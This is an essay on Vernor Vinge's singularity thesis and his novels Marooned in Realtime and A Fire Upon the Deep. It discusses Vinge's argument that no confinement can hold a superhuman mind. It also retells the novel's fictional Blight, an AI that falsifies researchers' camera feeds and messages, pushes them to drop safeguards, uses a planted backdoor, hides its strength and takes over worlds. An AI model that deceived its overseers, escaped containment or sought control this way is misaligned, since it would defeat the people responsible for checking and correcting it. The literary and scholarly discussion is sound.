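# Vernor Vinge's novels on the singularity and hostile superintelligence

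## Vinge's singularity thesis and the problem it set him as a novelist

Vernor Vinge (1944–2024) was an American mathematician, computer scientist and science fiction writer. He taught at San Diego State University until 2000, wrote mostly in the summers and over Christmas, and won five Hugo Awards, among the genre's main prizes. Outside science fiction, people know him for his idea of the Singularity. He held that technology would soon produce minds more intelligent than any human's, that this would end the human era, and that nobody living before it could foresee what would follow.

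Three of Vinge's novels centre on the Singularity. In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), humanity has disappeared and no one knows why. In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), researchers revive a hostile superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human at every kind of thinking. *Rainbows End* (2006) is set on the eve of the Singularity. Its plot centres on a mind-control technology, and one character may be an artificial intelligence. If Vinge's thesis is right, no one can write a realistic story about what follows the Singularity, and he wrote all three novels around that difficulty.

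### The thesis

Vinge first used the word "singularity" in this sense in 1982, on a panel at a conference of AI researchers. He said that people could understand the unexpected consequences of earlier inventions once they arrived, but would not be able to understand those of superhuman intelligence. He illustrated the difference in the Lightspeed interview *Vernor Vinge*. If a time machine brought Mark Twain into the 21st century, he would come up to speed in a day or two, but nobody could explain the same world to a goldfish.

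Vinge put the idea into print in January 1983, in an opinion piece for the magazine *Omni*. He later listed it in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* as his first published attempt at the subject. He wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a point as closed to human understanding as the "knotted space-time" inside a black hole. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, under *Singularity*, quotes that passage and a 2001 remark in which Vinge gave as his reason that the creative impetus would no longer come from humans after that point.

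The full argument followed in a talk at a NASA symposium in March 1993. The abstract of the paper, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly after. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a slightly changed version, appeared in the *Whole Earth Review* that winter and described four routes to superhuman intelligence. Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, might wake up as a single entity. Links between people and computers might become so close that the users count as superhuman. Or biologists might improve the human brain directly. The first three routes depend on better computer hardware, and Vinge based his predicted date mainly on the steady growth of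 hardware.

Vinge expected superhuman intelligence to set off runaway progress. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works. Humans can imagine the results of an action before taking it, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that a mind that ran such simulations at far higher speed would be as far from humans as humans are from the lower animals, and could use that speed to make still more intelligent minds. He took this idea from the statistician I. J. Good, who had argued in the 1960s that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design better machines, which would design better ones still. Good thought such a machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Vinge rejected that proviso, arguing that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

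Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a different quality. To illustrate the difference, he imagined speeding up a dog's mind, and doubted that a thousand years of dog thought would add up to one human insight. He complained that most speculation assumed the weak kind, and thought the strong kind was a better guide to the world after the Singularity.

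Vinge thought that even the weak kind of superhuman mind could defeat any plan to confine it. Eric Drexler, a theorist of nanotechnology, had proposed confining superhuman machines and using only those of their results that people had examined. Vinge asked the reader to imagine being shut in a house, with limited data access to masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would find a way out within some years of their own time, which would be only minutes for the masters. Vinge also objected to building rules into the machine's mind, because rules strict enough to work would make it less able than a machine without them, and competitors would favour the dangerous version. He argued that competition would defeat a ban too, since every advance in automation brings such an economic or military advantage that a country which forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first.

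These objections differ in strength. The prisoner argument is about ability, and it applies as long as the captors have to communicate with the captive at all. The argument about rules is about incentives. It shows only that a safe superintelligence would lose the race, not that one is impossible, and it assumes that making a superintelligence safe makes it less capable.

Vinge's claim that the future past the Singularity is unknowable is in some tension with his speculation about it. He wrote that he had only analogies to offer, and then wrote that humanity might become physically extinct, or that minds equivalent to human ones might survive as components inside larger machines, which he found possibly more frightening. The two positions are consistent if he was predicting what the new minds would be able to do to people and leaving open what they would want. He did not spell this out, and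 his readers have tended to adopt whichever position suited their purposes.

The most hopeful part of the essay is about intelligence amplification, Vinge's term for reaching superhuman intelligence by linking people to computers instead of building a separate machine mind. He thought this would be easier, since evolution had already solved the hardest problems in humans, and he proposed modest projects such as chess tournaments for teams of a human and a computer. It would also let people take part. A friend in robotics told him that the future would not be unintelligible to someone whose own intelligence was increasing with it, and that he intended to be such a person. Vinge had hoped to find this approach clearly safer as well, but admitted that he had not. Amplified individuals might form "a rather sinister elite", and humans carry millions of years of deadly competition in them, so a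 mind built from nothing might turn out kinder.

### Where the forecast stands

The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent thirty years predicting results within the next thirty, so Vinge gave specific dates: he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. He also described what would happen if it never came. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, or if the philosophical arguments against machine minds are right, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work. The result would be very powerful machines that never woke up. In an interview that the novelist Jo Walton quoted in *A Finite Future* (2011), Vinge still expected the Singularity by 2030, barring a catastrophe such as nuclear war.

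In December 2026, Vinge's window has four years left. The event as he defined it, a mind smarter than humans in every way that humans are smart, has not happened, but neither has the early levelling-off. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) discusses that result in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* and still doubts that a runaway will happen. He grants that present systems can improve parts of their own machinery, but says they pursue objectives that people set, and he sees no way for that process to yield new conceptual frameworks at an accelerating pace. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took the opposite view in June 2025: "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Klainerman gives good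 reason to ask what mechanism would produce a runaway, but his argument rests on how today's systems work, so it gives less reason to be confident about what will happen by 2030.

### The wall across the future

Vinge thought that writers of "hard" science fiction, which tries to respect known science, had felt the effect of the Singularity before anyone else because they write specific stories about what technology may do. In the 1993 essay he described them running into "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place the unimaginable millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations ended in the unknowable within decades. Even an empire of a few planets seemed to belong to a time after humans.

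The problem was personal for Vinge, who recalled in *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* that as a boy in the 1950s he had wanted interstellar empires, artificial intelligence and effective immortality, and that all of it had seemed possible. In a 2003 interview with Jayme Lynn Blaschke, he described a conflict between his taste for hard science fiction and his taste for stories on the grand scale of Olaf Stapledon, whose books span the histories of whole species. The events in such stories now looked likely to come after the human era, and neither he nor his audience was post-human.

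Vinge encountered the problem before he had a name for it. In 1962, in his last year of high school, he planned a story about the first man with a direct link between mind and computer. His younger sister told him the plot sounded dull except for the part about the chimpanzee, so he wrote the chimpanzee's story and meant to write the important one, with a human hero, later. In "Bookworm, Run!", published in the magazine *Analog* in 1966, a chimpanzee named Norman has a surgically improved brain and a link to a United States government database. He accidentally learns the country's secrets, realises that he has committed a serious crime, and runs. The army catches him, but only after he has proved a match for the best the country can offer. Mark Olson observes in *Singularity*, a survey of Vinge's fiction, that giving humans the same link would change them and their society beyond recognition.

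When Vinge tried to sell the sequel about the human, John W. Campbell, the editor of *Analog*, rejected it. As Vinge told the story, Campbell explained, "You can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Norman starts below human intelligence and rises to about the reader's level. He is overwhelmed by facts, fond of adventure novels and afraid of punishment, and any reader can follow him. The human hero would have started at the reader's level and become more intelligent than the reader.

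The blogger James Wallace Harris finds Campbell's reasoning silly. In Classics of Science Fiction's *If We Can't Imagine Human Superintelligence, Can We Describe It in Fiction* (2025), he points out that Campbell printed stories of space travel long before NASA existed and had already published *Slan*, A. E. van Vogt's novel about superhumans. Harris adds that a dog cannot comprehend reading but understands a good deal about its owner. His best examples, though, are characters who need less sleep, learn languages quickly or have well-chosen genes, and he calls them believable because they stay near the top of the existing human range. He says the transformed humans in Arthur C. Clarke's novels are almost impossible to imagine. Harris therefore concedes most of what Campbell meant, since a writer could understand a good deal about a superior mind and still be unable to tell its story.

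Vinge's fiction from then on largely consists of ways around this problem. The bluntest is a disaster. In the *Omni* piece he wrote that a story set more than a century ahead needs a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough for the world to remain intelligible, and twenty years later he gave Blaschke much the same advice. In *The Peace War* (1984), a seizure of power and a series of plagues hold progress back instead. Another way is to let the characters skip the event, as they do in *Marooned in Realtime* by passing the time inside spheres where time stops. A third is to change physics so that superhuman minds cannot exist everywhere, as he did in *A Fire Upon the Deep*. Vinge cheerfully called this "a magical assumption". A fourth is to stop just short of the event, as he did in *Rainbows End*.

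Vinge once wrote about humans from a society beyond the Singularity, in the story "Original Sin" (1972), and relied on hints. One of them asks in passing whether anyone remembers spaceships. Their only visible tool resembles a pile of cloth with a sparkle of light in it, which they fold and finger until things happen. They know that the human police have noticed them when they begin to suffer runs of bad luck. Olson admires how much this suggests without describing anything. Hints work for a short story, where the reader needs only a glimpse. For a full-length attempt, Vinge pointed to Charles Stross's *Accelerando*, which he called probably the most courageous walk into the Singularity. He noted that by the time the book reaches the 2070s, Stross himself no longer claimed to be describing what such a world would be like.

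### "True Names"

The novella "True Names" (1981) was Vinge's first story of an AI trying to seize control. Its hero, a hacker who goes by Mr. Slippery, belongs to the Coven, a group that meets in a medieval fantasy world its members have built on the computer network. They hide their real identities from the government and from one another. A newcomer called the Mailman begins to take over the group. Two of the hackers investigate and find that the Mailman is an AI close to controlling the whole network, and with it the world. They defeat it, but only by gathering nearly as much power as it had, and they must then find a way to give that power up without exposing themselves to the government. The story treats two of the 1993 routes, a machine mind and amplified humans, as dangerous. In Noahpinion's *Go read some Vernor Vinge*, the economics writer Noah Smith picks out two of the story's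 assumptions: an AI can hijack any computer it can talk to unless another AI prevents it, and AIs will always seek more computing power. Smith wrote in 2024 that a security expert of the 2000s would have found the first assumption almost comically ignorant, but perhaps would no longer.

### How the idea reached writers on AI risk

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who became one of the best-known advocates of the view that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, recalled discovering the idea of the singularity in a volume of Vinge's stories he had borrowed from the library. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a mailing-list post of September 1998, he wrote that he had read on page 47 that history would reach a singularity where extrapolation breaks down and the world passes beyond human understanding. He thought that Vinge was right, and then thought, "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my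 life."

At first he urged people on towards the Singularity rather than warning them about it. In an essay published within months, he was sure that the "Powers", his word for superintelligences, would be ethical and that he would survive to become one. By 1998 he still expected them to be ethical, but thought that ethical Powers might still take humans apart for spare atoms. Even so, he called the Singularity "the only sane way to go". Vinge's sentence had persuaded him that the Singularity was coming, but gave him no reason to welcome or fear it.

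The political scientist Henry Farrell sees the same division throughout Silicon Valley's argument about AI. Writing on Programmable Mutter a few weeks after Vinge's death, he traced both sides to the 1993 essay and called the choice between them "Vinge's Fork". One side expects uncontrollable AI to crush human civilisation, and the other expects humans to flourish across the cosmos with AI's help. These positions correspond fairly well to the essay's sections on confinement and amplification. Farrell thinks both are misleading. He compares AI to markets and bureaucracies, which people made but do not fully understand. These systems have no will of their own, and societies have learned to moderate them and play them off against one another.

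Smith instead credits Vinge's fiction, "True Names" above all, with making him "the father of the Singularity", though he grants that the essays contain nearly all the concepts that AI engineers and their critics still argue about. Yudkowsky's account doesn't fit either view neatly. The fiction led him to a book of stories, but the sentence that changed his plans was a plain statement of the thesis. This is only one person's memory, but it suggests that the stories and the essays spread together.

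Vinge wrote explicitly about human extinction in 1993, and the mechanism he gave was Good's. Klainerman goes further back than Farrell and calls the 1983 piece the true origin of today's warnings that AI could cause human extinction. This overstates its role, because the passage he quotes is about a world that people can no longer understand.

Walton thinks the Singularity "completely kooky" but admires what believing in it did for Vinge's novels. He wanted to write about ordinary people flying spaceships and having adventures, but he expected the Singularity to make such people impossible, so he had to keep inventing reasons why it had not happened. She compares this constraint to the strict verse forms that pushed Frost and Keats to their best lines. Her main example is *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999), in which humans have spread between the stars but can never build a true AI or travel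 faster than light. They have known this for thousands of years and call the things they cannot have the Failed Dreams. Walton says many novelists can write a character whose hopes have come to nothing, but Vinge wrote whole societies of them. Most people in these societies are content to trade, fall in love and raise children with the technology they have.

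## Marooned in Realtime (1986): humanity disappears and no one knows why

The characters of *Marooned in Realtime* miss the Singularity because they are inside bobbles when it happens. A bobble is an impenetrable mirrored sphere inside which time stops for a period that its maker sets in advance. Someone who enters a bobble set for a thousand years comes out a thousand years later without having aged or noticed anything. Vinge invented the device for *The Peace War*, in which the Peace Authority uses it to control the planet. By the time of the sequel, people also use bobbles as shields, for storage and in spaceships. Wil Brierson, the detective hero, was investigating a routine theft when a criminal bobbled him ten thousand years into the future, permanently separating him from his wife and children.

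Everyone whose bobble opens after a certain date in the 23rd century finds the Earth empty of people, with only ambiguous clues about why. Yelén and Marta Korolev, a couple from shortly before the disappearance, set out to gather everyone who remains. They travel forward in time by bobble, collecting others whose bobbles burst along the way. After fifty million years, the human race numbers some 300, according to the Publishers Weekly review of *Marooned in Realtime*. The Korolevs are waiting for one more bobble, which holds about a hundred members of the Peace Authority. They calculate that these people will give the group just enough genetic diversity to avoid dying out.

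The survivors fall into two resentful classes. The "low-techs" have roughly the technology of the late 21st century. The "high-techs" left later and own spaceships, bobblers they control by thought, and medicine that holds off ageing indefinitely.

### The murder and the missing species

When the group jumps ahead to meet the Peace Authority's bobble, someone hacks the Korolevs' computers so that Marta stays outside. According to Fantasy Book Cafe's review of *Marooned in Realtime*, the hack seals everyone else away for a hundred years, and Marta lives alone on the planet for about forty of them before dying of old age. Yelén recruits Brierson because he is the only one with experience solving crimes, though his son's novels made him out to be a greater detective than he was. The killer has to be one of the seven remaining high-techs, and Brierson does not rule out Yelén. Della Lu, a former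 Peace Authority agent who has lived nine thousand years, most of them alone in space, helps him with the technology.

Brierson asks the high-techs about the murder and about what they think happened to the human race, so Vinge explores the second mystery through the investigation of the first. Brierson solves the murder, and Jo Walton, in Reactor's *Murder in deep time* (2009), calls the diary Marta kept during her years alone the key to who killed her. When the killer comes to believe that Brierson is close, he seizes every high-tech system except Lu's and attacks. Lu wins, but about half of the remaining humans die. Brierson then exposes the killer, for whom Yelén devises a punishment, and a second villain, who had sabotaged the Korolevs' medical equipment and the bank of fertilised eggs they meant to use to repopulate the Earth. The second villain flees for his life, and Brierson captures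 his hidden egg bank, which gives humanity another chance to survive.

Publishers Weekly called the mystery "a bust" because few of the characters are more than stick figures, but it does show by contrast how hard humanity's disappearance is to investigate. Brierson has a victim's diary, living suspects and a crime of a kind he understands. Nobody left an account of the disappearance, and everyone he can question survived only because they were somewhere else at the time.

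### The argument from growth

Some survivors suspect an alien attack, others a nuclear war or an ecological collapse, and others believe that the end of the world promised by religion came. Lu and another astronaut, Tunç Blumenthal, believe that humanity went through a Singularity.

Their case is an extrapolation, which Joshua Raulerson's introduction to *Singularities* (2013) quotes at length. Almost every measure of progress grew exponentially for two thousand years, and this was obvious from the 19th century on. People who projected the curves forward got results that looked absurd, such as vehicles faster than sound by the middle of the 20th century and men on the moon a little later, and both happened. By 2200 people could increase human intelligence itself, which the speaker calls "the basis of all progress". The speaker guesses that by about 2250 they could achieve any goal that a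 person can state objectively and without contradiction. Fifty years later there would still be goals and striving, but of a kind the survivors could not understand. The speaker therefore finds it absurd to call that time "the Extinction", and calls it a Singularity, "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied".

The argument depends most on what happens in 2200. Steady exponential growth has no date at which history breaks, because a quantity that doubles every twenty years keeps doing so, and people anywhere on the curve see much the same thing ahead of them. A break requires smarter people to also shorten the time to the next doubling.

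Critics tested this step in 1998, when the economist Robin Hanson organised a debate on Vinge's idea. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* records that he invited 34 people to comment and 13 did. Vinge replied, and a fortnight of open discussion followed on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists. Hanson himself objected that people make the easy improvements first, so the work can get harder as fast as the workers get smarter. He pointed out that computers had been making engineers more capable for decades without making chips improve any faster. He saw the same pattern in people: extra schooling eventually adds less to what students can do, factory workers improve more slowly over time, and average IQ scores rose for a century without speeding up. These are good reasons to doubt that feedback must produce a runaway, but they are weaker evidence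 about minds that can redesign themselves, since nobody in his examples could do that.

The physicist Michael Nielsen challenged the claim about goals by pointing to some that are clear but still look physically impossible, such as sending a signal faster than light or copying an unknown quantum state. Vinge agreed that these were good examples. He recalled that he had once made the claim himself, or perhaps "put the claim in the mouth of a character (which is always safer)". The concession does not weaken the novel much, since a society that could reach most of the goals its ancestors could name would still have moved far beyond them.

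### What the survivors and the stars add

Vinge supports the extrapolation with evidence from the survivors, who entered their bobbles at different points in an accelerating history. Even high-techs who left at slightly different times own noticeably different equipment. *Vinge's Road to the Singularity* (2012), a post on a personal blog, describes the most striking contrast. In the early 23rd century, a group of slightly superhuman people worked out how to distil antimatter directly from the sun. Another group, only two years later and a little more intelligent, found such projects boring. Such a change in two years makes it easier to believe that after fifty, people's interests would be beyond our understanding.

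However, the samples all come from before the event, and they fit at least one rival theory just as well. Each high-tech owns a larger arsenal than entire 20th-century countries did. A civilisation that armed individuals on that scale might well destroy itself, and its last decades would show the same rapid technological progress.

In her travels, Lu found that intelligent life is extremely rare. She came across the remains of two other civilisations, and both had vanished much as humanity had, without leaving proof of the cause. These discoveries suggest an answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans see no sign of aliens in a galaxy old and large enough to have produced many civilisations. Vinge implies that civilisations are visible only briefly because each soon reaches its own Singularity and passes out of sight.

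Three disappearances make a local accident less likely. But self-destruction could also be the usual fate of intelligent species, and an alien exterminator would leave the same empty planets. In his 1998 replies, Vinge conceded that he found self-destruction quite plausible, and wrote that if intelligence tends to destroy the species that have it, this would explain the Fermi paradox better than the Singularity does.

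That admission complicates the usual scholarly reading. Raulerson argues that Vinge introduces each rival theory only to dismiss it, rejecting the alien theory as too pessimistic and ecological collapse as "tree-hugging nonsense". On his account, Vinge thinks people are too resourceful to be wiped out by nuclear war, so "only one possible explanation remains". Stephens (2015) reads the novel in nearly the same way in *The Technological Singularity*, a master's thesis on the ideology of the idea. Both are right that Vinge arranges the arguments to favour the Singularity, since an author decides how convincing each character's case is. But "only one possible explanation" is too strong. As *Vinge's Road to the Singularity* observes, Vinge seems to favour the Singularity but never says so, and nothing in the plot confirms it.

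### Destroyed or transformed

If the disappearance was a Singularity, the survivors do not know whether to mourn. Critics have mostly been optimistic. SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* compares the novel's Earth to a playground abandoned by "an evolving humanity". Stephens imagines people who turned themselves into software or pure mind and beamed themselves into space, though he adds that the characters cannot say what became of them. The speech about growth assumes that somebody was still striving at the end, but it does not establish that these were the people of 2200, or that those people had any choice.

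Vinge saw transformation and destruction as compatible. In 1998 he wrote that his version of the Singularity unfortunately "does not preclude side-effects such as the destruction of humanity". In one scenario he sketched, two states run military programmes to build a superintelligence, each convinced that the first to succeed will win permanently. They spy on each other with better and better technology, and the race comes down to a few final hours in which both take enormous risks. He thought that this, unlike most wars, might be a real extinction event. Anyone whose bobble burst afterwards would find an empty planet, and Lu's curves would look exactly as they would if humanity had been transformed.

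The Korolevs' plan is therefore a gamble, because they want to rebuild civilisation and reach a Singularity of their own without knowing whether the last one was humanity's greatest success or its end. Vinge sympathised with them. When SFmag (2012) asked which of his characters was closest to him, he named Marta first, along with a heroine from his later novels, because both try to do good and get quarrelsome people to cooperate. In 3:AM's *time will tell*, he said the novel is about intelligence amplification. The risk in the book comes from people improving themselves, and no hostile superintelligence appears.

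In Hanson's debate, Eliezer Yudkowsky took a position similar to the Korolevs' but stronger. He held that every intelligent species goes through a Singularity, that humanity cannot avoid it, and that it is good. Vinge admitted to "great emotional resonance" with this view and said his own bias ought to make him careful. He noted that many of the most successful ideologies have claimed that something is both good and inevitable, whether or not either was true. His warning could also apply to the novel, in which Lu's dead civilisations suggest that the event is inevitable and the Korolevs believe it is good.

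### Can anyone predict what comes after?

The growth speech ends with models "beyond our intelligence", a conclusion that several of Hanson's commentators thought Vinge hadn't justified. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who later wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), one of the best-known books on AI risk, pointed out how strong the claim is. It means that people know nothing about the world after the Singularity and can never learn anything about it. Anyone who believed this would have no reason to try to make the Singularity go well.

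Bostrom thought it fairly safe to predict that a superintelligence would send out a wave of colonisation at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and he therefore rejected Vinge's answer to the Fermi paradox. His prediction conflicts with the novel's plot, because if Singularities lead to expansion, Lu should have met such a wave or found its traces. The empty galaxy she did find would then be evidence for self-destruction.

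Bostrom's main argument was about values. People will create superintelligences or turn into them, so people can influence what superintelligences will want. Superintelligences will be able to reshape the world as they like, so their values will largely determine what it becomes. A forecaster could list the few sets of values that influential people are likely to hold when the first superintelligence appears, and work out where each would lead. Bostrom admitted that this might be hard to work out, and that a superintelligence might end up with values its makers never intended, though he thought this would take a serious mistake. He also assumed that a superintelligence would keep its most basic values however intelligent it became.

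The novel's two groups from the early 23rd century are a possible counterexample to that last assumption. The later group may have wanted the same things as the earlier one and only found better means, in which case Bostrom's method still works. But if greater intelligence had changed what they cared about, a forecaster who knew the values of 2200 would know little about 2250. Bostrom was thinking mainly of minds that others design, and his method is harder to apply to people who rebuild themselves step by step.

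Vinge still felt that superhumans would be unknowable, but he conceded to his critics that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view that a human-level mind could understand higher ones in a general way, if slowly. He instead made the milder claim that superhumans' progress would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. He had also come to find it plausible that the conscious part of a superhuman mind would be no deeper than a person's, with extraordinarily good intuition underneath. Hanson replied on the mailing list that he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable". Nine days later, he complained that Vinge's concept now seemed to amount to "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

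The milder claim is enough for the story. The survivors have no clear record of humanity's last years, so they would not know why humanity disappeared even if they could fully understand the people who vanished.

Later work on AI safety distinguishes between predicting a superior mind's actions and predicting their outcome. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, quotes Bostrom's and Nielsen's objections and offers a short proof that nobody can consistently predict a superintelligence's specific actions, even knowing its goals. He argues that anyone who could would be able to make the same decisions and would therefore be just as intelligent, which contradicts the definition. The proof seems incomplete, since someone might predict a machine by running a copy of it. His examples are more persuasive. The developers of the chess computer Deep Blue did not know which moves it would make,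 but they knew that it would try to win. Researchers use the term "Vingean uncertainty" for being less confident about a more intelligent agent's exact actions but more confident about the outcome. That confidence requires some knowledge of the agent's goals, which Brierson and his companions lack.

The novel plays little part in these arguments. Yampolskiy takes Vinge's position from the 1993 essay, and a different book of Vinge's won Yudkowsky over. In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, the transhumanist philosopher Max More credits *Marooned in Realtime* with popularising the word "singularity".

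## A Fire Upon the Deep (1992): researchers revive a hostile superintelligence

Unlike *Marooned in Realtime*, *A Fire Upon the Deep* has many superintelligences, and one of them tries to take over a large part of the galaxy. The people who have to stop it are a librarian named Ravna Bergsndot, a revived space trader named Pham Nuwen, two plant-like merchants who ride wheeled carts, and two children stranded among medieval aliens. Vinge gives them a chance by letting the laws of physics vary from place to place.

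### The Zones of Thought

The galaxy has four Zones. The Unthinking Depths surround the core, and hardly any intelligence can function there, in a brain or a machine. Pham and his crew once strayed to the edge of the Depths and became so stupid that he suspects the crew died because he tampered with the life support.

The Slow Zone comes next and contains Earth. People can think there, but nothing travels faster than light and nobody can build a true artificial intelligence. The Beyond lies further out. Its ships outrun light, its machines can be as intelligent as people, and a message network called the Known Net links hundreds of millions of worlds. Conditions improve gradually with distance from the core, so a ship at the bottom of the Beyond covers about one light-year a day, while one in the middle covers twenty or more an hour. The Transcend is the outermost Zone and the only one where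 a superintelligence can exist at full strength. Civilisations from the upper Beyond sometimes move there and become godlike beings called Powers.

In his introduction to a new edition, the critic John Clute (2020) traces the idea to Poul Anderson's *Brain Wave* (1954), in which the solar system drifts out of a region that had always dulled human minds. Vinge turned Anderson's one-time escape into a permanent feature of the galaxy's geography. Clute thinks Vinge was the only one of the writers then reviving space opera to build a galaxy "truly fit for stories to be told within".

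The setting works for stories because the Powers can't easily enter the lower zones. Vinge told Prometheus (1999), a libertarian science fiction magazine, that a superhuman creature entering the Slow Zone would die, suspend operations or become dumber. Ravna compares the Powers to beings on the surface of an ocean and everyone else to creatures in the abyss. She says the Powers fish and sometimes poison the upper waters, but can't effectively reach the bottom. Most don't want to. A Power rarely talks to lesser beings for more than five or ten years before it loses interest, changes into something else or dies. Characters with human-level intelligence can therefore live alongside superintelligences, and even affect what happens to them.

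Vinge called the Zones "just a fiction to make these stories possible" in the *Vernor Vinge Norwescon 33 Interview* (McCauley, 2009), so he did not mean them as a hypothesis about the real galaxy. *A Book to Make You Fall in Love with Science Fiction* (2017) praises him for escaping strict extrapolation while staying internally consistent, and he mostly did. But in a working note of June 1991, he worried that if brains function in the Slow Zone, machines equal to brains ought to function there too. His solution was to suppose that building one from scratch would take longer than a civilisation usually lasts. He was not sure how serious the problem was, but it is serious for anyone who wants to apply the novel to real AI, because only the Slow Zone's limit on machine intelligence keeps Earth safe from machine minds.

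### The archive

Explorers from Straumli Realm, a human civilisation in the High Beyond, find an archive just across the border in the Low Transcend that has been lost for five billion years. They build a research station there, the High Lab, and bring their families. In the prologue, Vinge (1992) has them joke about the curse of the mummy's tomb. They plan to stay a few years, learn a secret or two that will make Straum rich, and sell the location. They feel safe because the archive is only a library. It is not alive, and they read it with their own computers. The lab is more than a hundred light-years from Straum, and they can stop the work whenever the results differ from the records.

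In *Behind the Scenes of A Fire Upon the Deep*, written for an annotated electronic edition of the novel, Vinge recalls that in the first draft Straum was an empire that unleashed the Blight in a desperate attempt to avoid losing a war. He abandoned that version because Ravna's part of the plot was weak. The change removed the kind of arms race that worried him elsewhere. In the published book, no rival is close behind the researchers, and they could have taken longer or gone home.

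The archive contains recipes, and to read further the researchers have to build the machines that the recipes describe. Each step works, and their new network is faster than anything on Straum. Within about a year it has become more intelligent than they are, almost without their noticing, and their own computers are only terminals for it. The lab's isolation is part of the trap, because the archive had recommended, as a safety precaution, that supply ships stay away, so no outsider is there to notice anything wrong. As the Blight wakes, it falsifies what the staff see on their cameras and the messages they receive from home.

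Later in the book, Pham asks why such careful people didn't stop. Blueshell, one of the merchants, explains that nobody can properly test these recipes outside the Transcend, and that inside it the recipes become sentient when run on the machines they specify. Ravna guesses that the new devices would have leaked onto the lab's network and distorted the information there. She thinks cautious staff would have looked incompetent, and invented emergencies would have justified building stronger machines with fewer safeguards. The novel's best argument about containment is that the researchers can switch the system off until very late, but the system controls everything they would use to decide whether to do so.

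Two of them, Sjana and Arne Olsndot, become suspicious. Their allies in the network are two programs, made weeks earlier as copies of Sjana and Arne, that should not have survived. The staff put their children into cold sleep aboard a freighter and refit an armed frigate. The Blight knows about the escape and tolerates it because the humans are still somewhat useful. Moments before it reaches full strength, it finds an inventory record showing that someone loaded a data container onto the frigate a hundred hours earlier.

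The frigate's crew have shut down most of their sensors and refuse all communication, but the ship cannot make its faster-than-light jump without a sensor that reports faults in the drive. The Blight aims a communications laser at that sensor and enters the ship's software through a backdoor it had planted. It tries to cancel the jump but fails, and the frigate explodes. The Blight hardly notices the freighter getting away, although the freighter is carrying the thing the Blight has most reason to fear.

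In his 1993 essay, Vinge also doubted that anyone could confine a superhuman mind. The frigate episode shows how confinement could fail technically, since the crew close every channel except one that they cannot do without. In a note on the laser passage, Vinge observed that it might seem inconsistent with later chapters, where the Blight's fleet cannot take over the heroes' ship in the same way. The Zones could explain the difference, because the later chase takes place much nearer the Slow Zone, but the reader has to infer this.

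### How the Blight spreads

Straum falls first, and Blueshell and his mate Greenstalk, who stop there to trade, notice that some officials have begun to act as if someone else were controlling them. The Blight then spreads over ordinary communication links, capturing the authorities on each world and, through them, the population. Amy Harlib, reviewing the novel for Strange Horizons, writes that the Blight enslaves both natural and artificial minds. Clute describes "whole populations husked into obscene puppets". Nobody outside the conquered region knows how much of the victims remains. *An Expert Review of A Fire Upon The Deep*, a fan's long essay, quotes one character's guess that the region may contain no self-aware minds, "only billions of teleoperated devices".

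After a while the Blight stops growing and the panic on the Net fades. Observers decide that it has reached middle age, but it is about to attack Relay, the communications hub where Ravna works. One of Relay's customers is a Power nicknamed Old One, which has dismissed the Blight as a pitiful creature and has been buying up the hub's capacity so that it can study events at Straum. Self-copying machines, smuggled in over several weeks, destroy Relay. The attack is mainly a diversion while the Blight consumes Old One in the Transcend. As it dies, Old One forces part of its mind into Pham, whom it had rebuilt from old corpses to serve as its agent, and tells Ravna to flee to the bottom of the Beyond.

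Vinge did not carefully plan the Blight's pause before the attack, though it looks like a clear example of an AI hiding its strength until it can win. In June 1991 he wrote in the manuscript that it was not clear to him why the Blight had slowed down, unless it was planning to attack Old One.

Meanwhile, the freighter has landed on a planet at the bottom of the Beyond. Its inhabitants, the Tines, resemble dogs, and each Tine person is a pack of several animals thinking together. One faction kills Sjana and Arne and keeps their son Jefri, while a rival kingdom takes in their daughter Johanna. Ravna, Pham and the two merchants set out to rescue the children and recover whatever the freighter carries.

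During the journey, rumours circulate on the Net that the Blight spreads through humans, and fanatics who believe this destroy Sjandra Kei, Ravna's home human civilisation. The crew also learn that the Blight can take over any member of the merchants' species through the carts that give them movement and short-term memory. The species has trusted these carts for longer than most civilisations last. Pham stops trusting Blueshell and Greenstalk, although neither has done anything wrong. Blueshell later dies saving Jefri.

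### Countermeasure

Countermeasure, which has no consciousness of its own, has spent the voyage on the freighter's walls, looking like mould. Something more powerful than the Powers designed it to work in the lower Zones. Pham, guided by what Old One left in him, merges with it as the Blight's fleet closes in.

Countermeasure first draws energy from the local sun, which goes dark, and pulls the boundaries of the Zones inward, giving the planet the physics of the High Beyond for a few minutes. The pursuing ships speed up. Then the boundary rebounds and the Slow Zone surges outward. Pham guesses that it may extend thousands of light-years, possibly far enough to seal up the Blight itself. The fleet is thirty light-years away when the wave passes over it. Survivors of Sjandra Kei have already sacrificed themselves to destroy the fleet's only ships that could travel quickly below the speed of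 light, so the rest will need about a thousand years to arrive.

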